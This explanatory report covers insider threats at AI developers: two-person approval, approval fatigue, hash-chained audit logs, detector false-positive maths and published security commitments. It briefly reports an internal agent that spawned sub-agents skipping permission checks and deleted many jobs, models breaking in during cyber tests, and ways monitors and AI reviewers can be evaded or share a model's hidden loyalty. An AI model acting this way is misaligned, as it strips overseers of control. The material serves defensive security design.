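When a launch order reaches an American Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must do the same. The US Air Force also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. But the officers check only that the order is genuine, and the president can give it without anyone else's consent.

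Many banks split a vault's combination between two employees so that neither can open it alone. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) describes how the US Navy began requiring two people to handle encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold some to the Soviet Union.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, adopted the two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. That June, its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). He then announced that administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that server rooms would require two people to enter. About 15,000 sites needed the change. Schneier called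 the rule effective but expensive, and easy for the agency to introduce.

The NSA struggled to put its two-person rule into practice. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven of the 40 security measures that the agency began after the Snowden leak. Two were fully in place, three were not working effectively, and two, including the two-person rule for server rooms, were only partly in place. Inspectors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had no guidance on who should hold the keys, and it had not reduced the number of people with privileged access. Government Executive (2017) overstated the agency's progress when it listed the two-person rule among the steps the NSA had implemented. In July 2018, the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency still had not implemented plans for multi-person access, according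 to a press article copied to the Interesting People mailing list.

The NSA had money, a strong motive and five years, so an AI company shouldn't assume that announcing a rule is most of the work of implementing it. But most of the company's sensitive changes pass through a few central software systems, which are easier to control than doors and server racks at thousands of sites.

### From request to record

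NIST, the US standards agency, lists the two-person rule as "dual authorization", control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation decides which commands are sensitive, and its systems block them until two authorised people approve. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Software companies do something similar in code review, where a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the product.

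For a new line in a chatbot's system prompt, the full procedure might look like this:

1. **Request.** An engineer submits the exact new wording and the reason for it.
2. **Independent check.** The system assigns a second person, who compares the new text with the old and confirms the reason with whoever wanted the change.
3. **Approval.** The second person approves or refuses from their own account, with their own hardware key. An approval covers only that exact wording and expires after a few hours.
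4. **Execution.** Software puts the approved text into service, so the engineer never touches the live version.
5. **Record.** The system stores the request, the reason, both names and the final text where neither person can edit them.

If an approval doesn't cover the exact wording of a prompt change, the engineer can get a harmless line approved and then change it. If the engineer can still edit the live prompt directly, they can skip the review entirely. xAI already had a review for prompt changes in May 2025, and someone got around it.

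### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each approver has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the true rate. If two particular people must both approve, and their chances of being corrupt are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, a hundred times smaller than with one approver.

In practice the chances are rarely unrelated. Two colleagues may share a grievance, a manager or a friend who makes them both an offer. If p is each person's chance of being corrupt and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 when there is no connection and 1 when they are always both corrupt or both honest, then:

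P(both corrupt) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.1 raises the risk to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times as high as before. With a correlation of 1, the formula gives p, so the second approver adds no protection.

The size of the pool matters even more. Many companies let any two qualified employees approve a change, because it saves waiting. The chance that a pool of n people contains at least two corrupt ones is:

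P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| People who may approve | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |

With fifty possible approvers, the two-person rule is still much better than letting any one of them act alone. But the chance that two corrupt people could satisfy it is almost 900 times as high as with one fixed pair.

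That risk assumes a corrupt requester can send the change to a corrupt colleague. If software picks the approver at random, the requester has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting another corrupt person. Even if every corrupt member of the fifty tried once, the chance that any of them succeeded would be at most 0.5 per cent. A resubmitted request should go back to the same approver, so that the requester can't keep withdrawing the change and trying again until the software picks a corrupt colleague.

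A company should therefore keep the pool small and assign the second approver. But with only two approvers, an attacker knows whom to approach, and work stops when one is ill. Banerjee and Aarne similarly warn that splitting knowledge of data filters between teams concentrates power among the few researchers who understand them. A pool of five to ten seems a reasonable compromise for most sensitive changes.

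### Approvers who don't check

These figures assume that an honest approver always stops a bad change, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. Some of the best evidence on this comes from hospitals. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of those doses. Two nurses nearly always checked them, but the second nurse did so independently for only 36 doses, or 1 per cent. Usually the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second. The researchers found no significant link between the compulsory checks and fewer errors.

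Errors were less common when a second check was optional and nurses chose to do one. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to check, although the doses may also have differed. Nurses look for honest mistakes rather than sabotage, so the error rates don't carry over to AI companies, but the lack of independence between the two checkers probably does. An engineer who walks a colleague through a change and then asks for approval is doing the same thing as the first nurse.

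Programmers also miss a lot unless they know what to look for. In an experiment with 150 participants, Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) found that asking code reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. An AI developer could easily do something similar, for example by adding a question to the approval page for prompt changes about whether the new line favours any person, company or political group.

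People who approve an AI agent's actions face far more requests than a nurse or code reviewer. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most actions that a programming agent requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic nevertheless warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. An attacker who can influence the agent would benefit from this fatigue without having to corrupt the user.

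Inattention can do more damage than collusion. If an honest approver misses a share m of bad changes, the chance that a given requester is corrupt and gets a bad change past a randomly assigned approver is:

P(bad change passes) = p × [p + (1 − p)m]

If p is 1 per cent and approvers miss half of all bad changes, the risk is about 0.5 per cent, fifty times the 0.01 per cent for perfectly attentive approvers. The correlation in the earlier example raised the risk only elevenfold, so making approvers more attentive may be more useful than investigating their friendships.

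A company can find out what its approvers miss by occasionally sending them a bad change on purpose, in a form that can't take effect even if they approve it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest "canary testing" for data filters, planting malicious samples that the filters should catch. The same idea works for people. A handful of planted changes a year won't measure one person's attention precisely, but the combined results would show whether the team misses one change in ten or most of them. The company should use the results to improve the process. If people lose their jobs over a missed test, they may start refusing everything that looks unfamiliar.

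### Overrides, managers and duplicate accounts

NIST cautions that waiting for two approvals can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. Most companies therefore need an emergency override, which a corrupt insider would want to exploit. A sensible compromise is to let one person stop something but require two people to start it. One engineer could then switch off a misbehaving chatbot or restore its last approved prompt, but would need a colleague's approval to add anything new. The restored version should be recent, since xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on the return of old instructions. Any other use of the override should alert several people at once, and someone who wasn't involved should review it the next day.

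A manager shared by both people can defeat the rule without breaking it. If the person who wants a change supervises both the requester and the approver, the record shows two names even though only one person made the decision. The president's power over missile crews and executives' ability to override controls create the same problem on a larger scale. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a trade article about kidnappings at banks, recommends that security guards report to their own company's contracts manager instead of the site manager, because robbers might force a site manager to use authority over the guards to help them. An AI company could likewise choose its second approvers from a department with a different head, and give the requester's manager no say in their pay so that they are freer to refuse.

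One person may also hold two accounts. Administrators often have an ordinary login and a more powerful one, and some engineers control automated accounts that can approve routine changes. The software therefore has to check that the two approvals come from different people. An outsider with two stolen logins can also satisfy a badly designed rule. In 2020, hackers obtained four logins by phoning Twitter's staff.

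AI agents give one person a newer way to fill both roles in a two-person rule. If an engineer's agent writes a change and the engineer approves it, the record may show a separate author and reviewer even though only one person was involved. Such a change still needs approval from a second person.

### The Northern Bank robbery

A two-person rule is weakest when an attacker can threaten both people. On the night of 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two officials of Northern Bank in Belfast, Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward. They held Ward's family at home and took McMullan's wife away. The next day both men went to work as usual. Ward first carried about £1 million out in a bag as a trial run. The two men then loaded a van with cash from the vault, and loaded it again when it returned, telling the bank's security staff that they were moving rubbish. The gang took £26.5 million,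 and none of its members entered the bank, according to the Associated Press article *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*.

The robbers probably took two families because the vault was under dual control, but nobody has proved it. In Associated Press' *Record $39M Robbed From N. Ireland Bank* (2004), John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, said the gang had probably targeted two officials because there were "two lots of combinations on the vault". He was an outside expert commenting a day after the robbery. Later reporting supports him, since both men were key holders and entered the codes that opened an outer and an inner door.

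Prosecutors argued at Ward's trial in 2008 that knowing the key holders and their rota was an "essential prerequisite" for the robbery, as The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports. They also alleged that Ward was involved and had changed the rota to put himself on duty with McMullan. But the prosecution later accepted that the change was a chance decision by management, and the judge pronounced Ward not guilty, according to Reuters' *Belfast man walks free in 27 million pound bank heist case*. No court has established who planned the robbery or why they chose these two men.

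Dual control can still help against coercion, even though it didn't prevent the robbery. In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold a hostage to make someone else commit a crime. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006) argues that the rule forces kidnappers to run two operations at once or choose another target. O'Connor thought the Belfast gang needed more than a dozen members, including at least four to guard each family. The rule made the robbery harder, but £26.5 million made the effort worthwhile.

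IFSEC Insider is less optimistic about having both approvers on the same site, because a coerced employee can often persuade a colleague to help. It recommends a second or third control from a remote location, with a duress procedure, an agreed way for a victim to raise the alarm without the attacker noticing. In Belfast, a remote controller who had to speak to both men before the vault opened might have heard that something was wrong. Staff whose families are in danger may still, understandably, choose not to give the signal.

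Delays can also help. In 1875 a gang in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage and demanded that he open the vault. He couldn't, because the bank had installed a time lock a few days earlier, and the gang left without harming anyone. IFSEC Insider warns that time locks work less well against modern gangs. The Belfast gang held its hostages until the vault was in use the next day.

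Kidnapping is a more plausible way to steal from an AI company than to alter its model. Stolen money or weights are gone once the thieves have them. But if a gang kidnaps two engineers' families to make them edit a system prompt, the engineers can report it as soon as their families are safe, and the company can reverse the edit within minutes. To make the change last, the attacker would have to keep both engineers frightened for months, which suits blackmail better than kidnapping. Assigning the approver at random after the request arrives also helps, because the attacker can't know in advance which second family to threaten.

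### Where AI developers apply the rule

The clearest public account of a two-person rule for model weights is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account could reach the weights. A shorter statement from Anthropic describes the measure as borrowed from other security-conscious organisations.

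Anthropic designed this system mainly to prevent theft, and the standard it was meeting excludes insiders who can request such access. The report doesn't specify how many people can act as the second party or whether the requester may choose one, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table above applies. The report also lists "exceptions and bypasses" to Anthropic's controls as something still to reduce, a useful admission given what inspectors found at the NSA.

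Anthropic has a separate procedure for code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, particular teams own the most critical parts, and every change must have a digital signature. These measures are closer to what a defender needs against tampering, though the report's description of them does not mention system prompts, rating guidelines or reward models.

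Banerjee and Aarne propose the rule specifically to protect integrity. They want several people to authorise any change to a training dataset or to the filters that screen it. They also want several people to authorise a new model before a company puts it into service, and an independent check that it is the approved version. There is little public evidence of how widely developers do this.

| Action | Public information on multi-party approval | What a second person can realistically check |
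|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Anthropic requires it | Whether the reason is genuine and the access necessary |
| Change to a system prompt | xAI had a review in 2025 and promised to strengthen it | The whole text, in a few minutes |
| Change to rating guidelines | No published rule known | The whole text, though its effect on ratings is harder to predict |
| Change to a dataset or filter | Banerjee and Aarne propose it | Where the data came from and what changed, but not every example |
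| Replacement of a reward model | No published rule known | Its training records and its scores on test questions |
| Release of a model | Banerjee and Aarne propose it | Whether it is the tested version, and what the tests found |

The rule works best for prompts and rating guidelines, because a second person can read the whole change. One sentence in the guidelines can alter thousands of ratings, so it deserves at least as much care as a line of important code. The rule offers less for datasets, because a person skimming a sample would probably do no better than the filters that missed Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples. The second approver can still ask why an employee wants to replace 2,000 ratings on a Friday evening, which may reveal more than checking a sample would.

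### The cost in time, and AI reviewers

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures, which include this one, would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption. Experience with code review suggests the delay can be modest. Google requires a second person to review nearly every change to its code, and a study by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found that the median review there took less than four hours from start to finish. The typical change was 24 lines long, and a prompt edit is usually shorter. If a company makes twenty prompt edits a week and each takes fifteen minutes to check properly, reviewing them takes five hours a week, spread across the whole pool of reviewers.

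Requiring two people to approve everything an AI agent does would be far too slow, since a busy agent may need permission many times an hour. Companies should require a second approver only for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and changes to the agent's own permissions. With fewer requests, people could also give each one more attention.

An AI model could do some of the reviewing. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A model can read every line of every change at any hour, and attackers can't coerce it by threatening its family. But when Anthropic introduced a mode in which a model checks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, it reported that the checker missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that had gone further than the user wanted, though a tired person clicking "approve"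 might well miss more.

Suppose a human approver misses half of all bad changes and an AI reviewer misses 17 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 8.5 per cent of bad changes get past both. That is a large improvement for very little money, but it depends on the AI reviewing changes as well as the human, and on the attacker not knowing how the AI behaves. An insider who can run the same model privately can reword a change until it passes, which they can't do with a colleague without arousing suspicion.

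An AI reviewer may also share the faults of the model it is checking. If a developer's model has a secret loyalty, another copy of it may approve changes that serve that loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. An AI company could do the same for its most sensitive changes, if it is willing to show those changes to a rival's model.

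A developer that lets an AI model act as one of the two approvers gives that vote to the people who control the model. Anyone who can edit the model's instructions without a second person's approval can decide what it approves. Changes to those instructions should need two human approvers, neither of whom relies on the model's advice.

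## Access logs and the detection of insiders

Some bad changes will get past even two approvers. The company can then work out what happened only if its systems kept a record at the time that the people involved couldn't edit afterwards. Such records, usually called access logs or audit logs, are very good for reconstructing an incident but much less useful for identifying a corrupt employee beforehand.

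### What a useful record contains

An entry for an oversight action should identify who acted, what they changed, when they did it and who approved it, and should preserve the state of the system before and after. For an edit to a system prompt, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Engineer 417, with their own hardware key, on their office laptop | Whether the login came from the usual device |
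| What | Line 12 of the public chatbot's system prompt | Which conversations the edit could affect |
| When | 3 March, 14:22, by the log server's clock | Which answers users received under the new text |
| Approval | Engineer 233, at 14:05, for one exact wording | Whether the approved text is the text that went live |
| State before | The full old prompt | What to restore |
| State after | The full new prompt | What the editor was trying to achieve |

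The last two fields are easy to leave out because they take the most space. Without them, the log shows that an engineer edited the prompt but not what the edit did. A dataset or set of weights is too big to copy into every entry, so the log can hold its fingerprint instead, as long as the company keeps the old version.

A company can help staff spot impersonation by sending each engineer a short daily list of the changes made from their account. An engineer whose password has been stolen may notice an edit they never made, but a bribed engineer will ignore the list.

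Logs should also record when staff view data without changing it. Ahmad Abouammo changed nothing at Twitter, and without the company's records of staff look-ups, prosecutors could not have shown which accounts he had opened. Logs should also include changes to the logging system itself and refused requests, since someone who asks four approvers in one afternoon may be looking for a careless one.

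### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An insider with enough access to change a model may also be able to change the log. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

H is a hash function, which turns text into a short code like the fingerprint of a signed prompt. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text. To compute each new code, h_i, the software joins the previous entry's code, h_{i−1}, to the text of the new entry and applies H to the result. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous code.

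Suppose a log has three entries, recording that Ana requested an edit, Ben approved it, and the edit went live. To hide his part, Ben later changes the approver's name in the second entry to Carla. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code recomputed after Ben's change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana requests edit 51 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Ben approves edit 51 (altered to "Carla approves edit 51") | b402 | e65d |
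| 3. Edit 51 goes live | 19fa | 40c8 |

Anyone who checks the log will compute e65d for the second entry and see that it doesn't match the stored code, b402. If Ben replaces b402 with e65d, the third entry's code, 19fa, stops matching because it depended on b402. He can then replace 19fa with 40c8, which makes the whole log consistent again. A computer could quickly do the same for a very long log.

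The only remaining sign of tampering is that the latest code has changed from 19fa to 40c8, so someone has to keep a copy of 19fa where Ben can't reach it, such as on another department's system or an outside auditor's. The copy also protects against deletion of the last entry, which leaves a log that is still a valid chain. If the company sends out a copy every hour, Ben has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed, so important actions should trigger a copy immediately.

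A hash chain can reveal that someone altered an entry, but it can't recover the original. Write-once storage preserves the original by blocking all requests to overwrite or delete it before a set date. However, an administrator who can shorten the retention period or close the storage account may still be able to destroy the records.

Public logs protect against a dishonest company as well as a dishonest employee. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new website certificates, the files that prove a site is genuine, unless their issuers have entered them in public logs. A site's owner can watch those logs for certificates it never requested. An AI developer could publish the latest code of its own log in a similar way. It could not then show one history to its auditors and another to a customer without someone noticing that the codes differ.

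The company can show a customer the log entry that concerns them, and prove that it belongs to the log, while keeping the other entries private. If the company arranges cryptographic hashes of the entries in a tree, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million.

### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Access logs can't help detect insiders if the system never writes the entries. The roughly 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 ran without the classifiers (automatic filters) that should have blocked help with biological weapons. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, explains that a single setting, a flag meant only for internal use, turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August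 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the fault in the same way. The conversations were kept, but the ones that needed review were not marked.

Neither account explains how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outsider reported that contractors were misusing an API key on the same platforms. One investigation may have led to the other, but that is a guess.

Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it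 very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about anyone who took a red-teaming job to get this access, because that person's questions would have looked like everyone else's red-teaming. Anthropic admits that someone could probably have done this. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged, someone with three bad transcripts among the 378 had about a 78 per cent chance of escaping notice. The review also looked for dangerous biology, not dishonest ratings, so it is no evidence either way about tampering with the training data.

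In its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. It now reasonably concludes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is more worrying than anything in the transcripts.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the disclosure, recommends that blocking and logging never depend on the same control. Like Banerjee and Aarne, it also suggests testing filters with planted samples. A weekly test on each platform would probably have exposed the fault in May 2025. Even just counting alarms might have exposed it. The later review flagged about 25 transcripts for every week of the gap, so a working filter should have raised alarms regularly, and a total of zero after a month would have been a reason to investigate.

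In a smaller incident from the same report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the incident came to light only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a log. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

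### Why most people a detector flags are innocent

A company that keeps good logs can have software search them for suspicious behaviour, such as downloads at odd hours or edits outside a person's normal work. In a report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic sets a goal of "eyes on everything", with logs of all critical development work and AI that searches them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

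The difficulty is that corrupt insiders are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and contractors, five of them compromised, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of the compromised people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 4.5 compromised people on average and about 50 innocent ones:

P(compromised, given a flag) = (0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.01 × 4,995) = 4.5 / 54.45 ≈ 8%

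So about eleven out of every twelve people under suspicion have done nothing wrong, even though this detector is far better than any real one is likely to be. If the company runs it every month and false flags occur at random, about 570 innocent people will come under suspicion at least once in a year.

| Approach | Compromised people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
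|---|---|---|---|
| The detector as described | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| False flags cut to 0.1 per cent | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| A second, unrelated check of equal quality on everyone flagged | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Watching only 50 people with powerful access, one of them compromised | 0.9 | 0.5 | 65% |

Following up a flag in the access logs with a second check seems to work best, but only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Any software that looks at working hours will flag an engineer who works at night because of a new baby. Asking the engineer's team what the late edits were for takes ten minutes and provides a different kind of evidence. Limiting the search to people with powerful access is also effective, and it spares everyone else from scrutiny.

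Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real cases. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents uses a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, leaving around 50 cases a week for staff to read. But thezvi points out that in two of Anthropic's evaluations this stage also discarded most of the real problems. A detector for corrupt staff would probably face a worse trade-off, because a company can record every step an AI agent takes, while people do a lot of their planning where no employer can see it.

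Monitoring everything is also expensive, so companies check samples. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors covered a quarter of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of another category of internal traffic. At 0.2 per cent, a sample has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one request from a harmful task spread over a hundred. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in the second category.

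### The recording device at OpenAI

In the most detailed public case of suspected insider spying at an AI company, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that the recorder was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, and that OpenAI dated its installation to about two days earlier. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

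According to the complaint, office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before staff found the recorder, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. This is weak evidence, since anyone in an office may walk past a room. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) describes more specific footage from 5 October, when a hidden camera allegedly caught him checking the device. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that he allegedly left a bag in another room the same day, and that OpenAI's security staff found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder inside.

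Records of what Alfozan typed suggest a plan, if the allegations are right. Between mid-August and mid-September, he allegedly asked a productivity tool many questions about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners usually met. Later in September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse asked about building and concealing a recorder. Prosecutors tie that account to Alfozan through details it shared with his own, but the defence could still dispute who typed the questions.

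None of these accounts mentions an alert about the questions before staff found the device. That isn't surprising, because employees often ask where meetings are, and software that flagged such questions would flag many employees. The questions became meaningful only once investigators knew about the recorder and had a short list of people to consider. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee.

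Alfozan didn't enter a plea at his first hearing, and one of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character". Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that the judge first ordered him held without bail as a flight risk. On 24 November, the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) says jury selection is set for 20 January. Prosecutors say his personal computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, made throughout September, which would mean somebody was recording for weeks before anyone noticed. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia.

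The charge is about eavesdropping. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, and there is no public evidence that anyone altered a model. The case is still somewhat relevant to integrity attacks, because recordings of executives' meetings could help an attacker learn who approves a release or imitate the executives convincingly.

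### Whether monitoring deters or only reconstructs

In most of the cases so far, records were more useful after the event than before it. Twitter's logs helped convict Abouammo, but he had left the company years before the FBI visited him. Coinbase's monitoring caught individual support agents while the thefts were going on, the best result in any of these cases, but the company connected the incidents only after it received a ransom email.

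Companies also collect records that nobody reads until something else goes wrong. In a letter to Anthropic about its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but didn't start reviewing them until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

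Deterrence is harder to see, because an employee who decides against taking a bribe leaves no trace. The evidence comes mostly from ordinary workplaces. Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software to spot theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. In an earlier field experiment, Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) studied a fundraising company that varied how often it caught its callers' false claims of success. Some callers cheated more when they noticed less checking, but many didn't cheat even when they could have got away with it.

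These results should carry over reasonably well to raters who take shortcuts, since their cheating is also small and repeated, and they also want to keep their jobs. The results are a poor guide to an engineer who makes one edit for a foreign government. A waiter learns from experience that the software works, while the engineer acts once and can plan around any monitoring they know about. Deterrence also has no effect on unwitting insiders, who don't know they are doing anything wrong.

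Monitoring can only deter people who know about it, so a company should tell staff that it records sensitive actions and that somebody reads the records, but not exactly which ones. thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, which excludes certain steps because they seem harmless. Reading a few random records from every category would take little effort, and no insider, human or AI, could then count on any type of action going unobserved.

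### What monitoring costs the staff

A mistaken flag can do lasting damage if managers treat it as proof of wrongdoing. The person may lose access or a promotion without learning why, and colleagues may become suspicious of them. Since most flags are wrong, someone outside the person's chain of command should first check the records quietly. The company can reverse a suspicious edit immediately without accusing anyone.

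Foreign staff are likely to face more than their share of suspicion, especially after a case like Alfozan's, but nationality is a very poor way to detect insiders. If 1,000 of the 5,000 people in the example were foreign, including all five who were compromised, a rule that flagged every foreigner would wrongly flag 995 people. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. A good plan gives most employees the access their work needs and isolates the few cases that require a licence, so it limits the damage an insider can do without treating a whole group as suspects.

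Low-paid workers tend to get the most intrusive monitoring, though they individually have the least power over a model. Scale AI faces complaints that it records raters' keystrokes every few seconds, while Anthropic acknowledged in August that its offline monitoring didn't cover all employees, or all activity on its most sensitive computers. A company worried about tampering should reverse these priorities. It should keep complete records of changes to prompts, datasets and reward models, which mostly concern senior staff. For raters, it should record the ratings and any later changes to them.

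Heavy surveillance might encourage misconduct. Chase Thiel and colleagues (2022) surveyed American employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to break rules, perhaps only because employers monitor troublesome workplaces. But in a follow-up experiment, participants told they were under surveillance also cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. The restaurant study found the opposite, possibly because its software looked for theft in sales records instead of watching the workers themselves.

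For security, the most serious drawback of monitoring is that staff who believe the company reads everything they write may not report a threat or a worry. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 will have made some of them more cautious. Colleagues often know things that logs don't contain, such as that someone has sudden money troubles or a new friend who asks strange questions. If ten colleagues each have a 20 per cent chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. If surveillance halves each person's chance, the overall chance falls to 65 per cent, and the monitoring would have to catch 69 per cent of the unreported cases to make up the difference.

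Staff need an unmonitored way to report problems, preferably through an outside organisation. The monitoring data also needs protection, because someone who can search every employee's activity could find out who spoke to an evaluator or who has a secret that could be used to blackmail them. The system should log every search of the data, and a search for a named person should need a second approver from outside the security team.

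## What developers disclose and what rules require

Customers and the public can't see most of the controls a developer places on its own staff. They rely on what the company publishes, either by choice or because the law requires it. These disclosures mainly cover theft, with much less about insiders who change how a model behaves.

### What Anthropic promises about its own staff

Anthropic has published a lot on this subject, so the gaps in its disclosures are the easiest to see. Its February 2026 risk report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: two involving chemical and biological weapons, one involving automated research, and sabotage, which Anthropic defines as an AI model tampering with an organisation on its own initiative. Anthropic considers whether a model might poison its successors' training data, but an employee doing the same would fall outside the category. Its separate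 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful acts play a central role.

Anthropic relies largely on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard to protect against threats from people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measures that standard by how well it stops attempts to steal model weights. It distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, out of scope.

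The exclusion therefore covers many of the people best placed to alter a model. A rater or an engineer who only edits system prompts might count as a basic insider, but the promise would still offer little protection against them. It concerns theft of the weights, which neither of them can access.

The August 2026 report keeps the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still aims its ASL-3 protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company says that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that exploit newly discovered software flaws.

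Anthropic lists ten security controls in that report. Some help only against theft, such as the limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which wouldn't stop someone from adding a line to a prompt. Others should also hinder tampering, including two-party approval for access to weights, a rule that only listed programs can run, and hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six, so readers can't tell whether two-party approval has a known weakness.

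Anthropic's general policy has become more ambitious on paper. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed the third version because it requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. The recommendation is sound because executives can easily override controls. But Anthropic keeps its recommendations for the industry separate from its own plans, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company says the goals in its roadmap, including those on security, are not "hard commitments".

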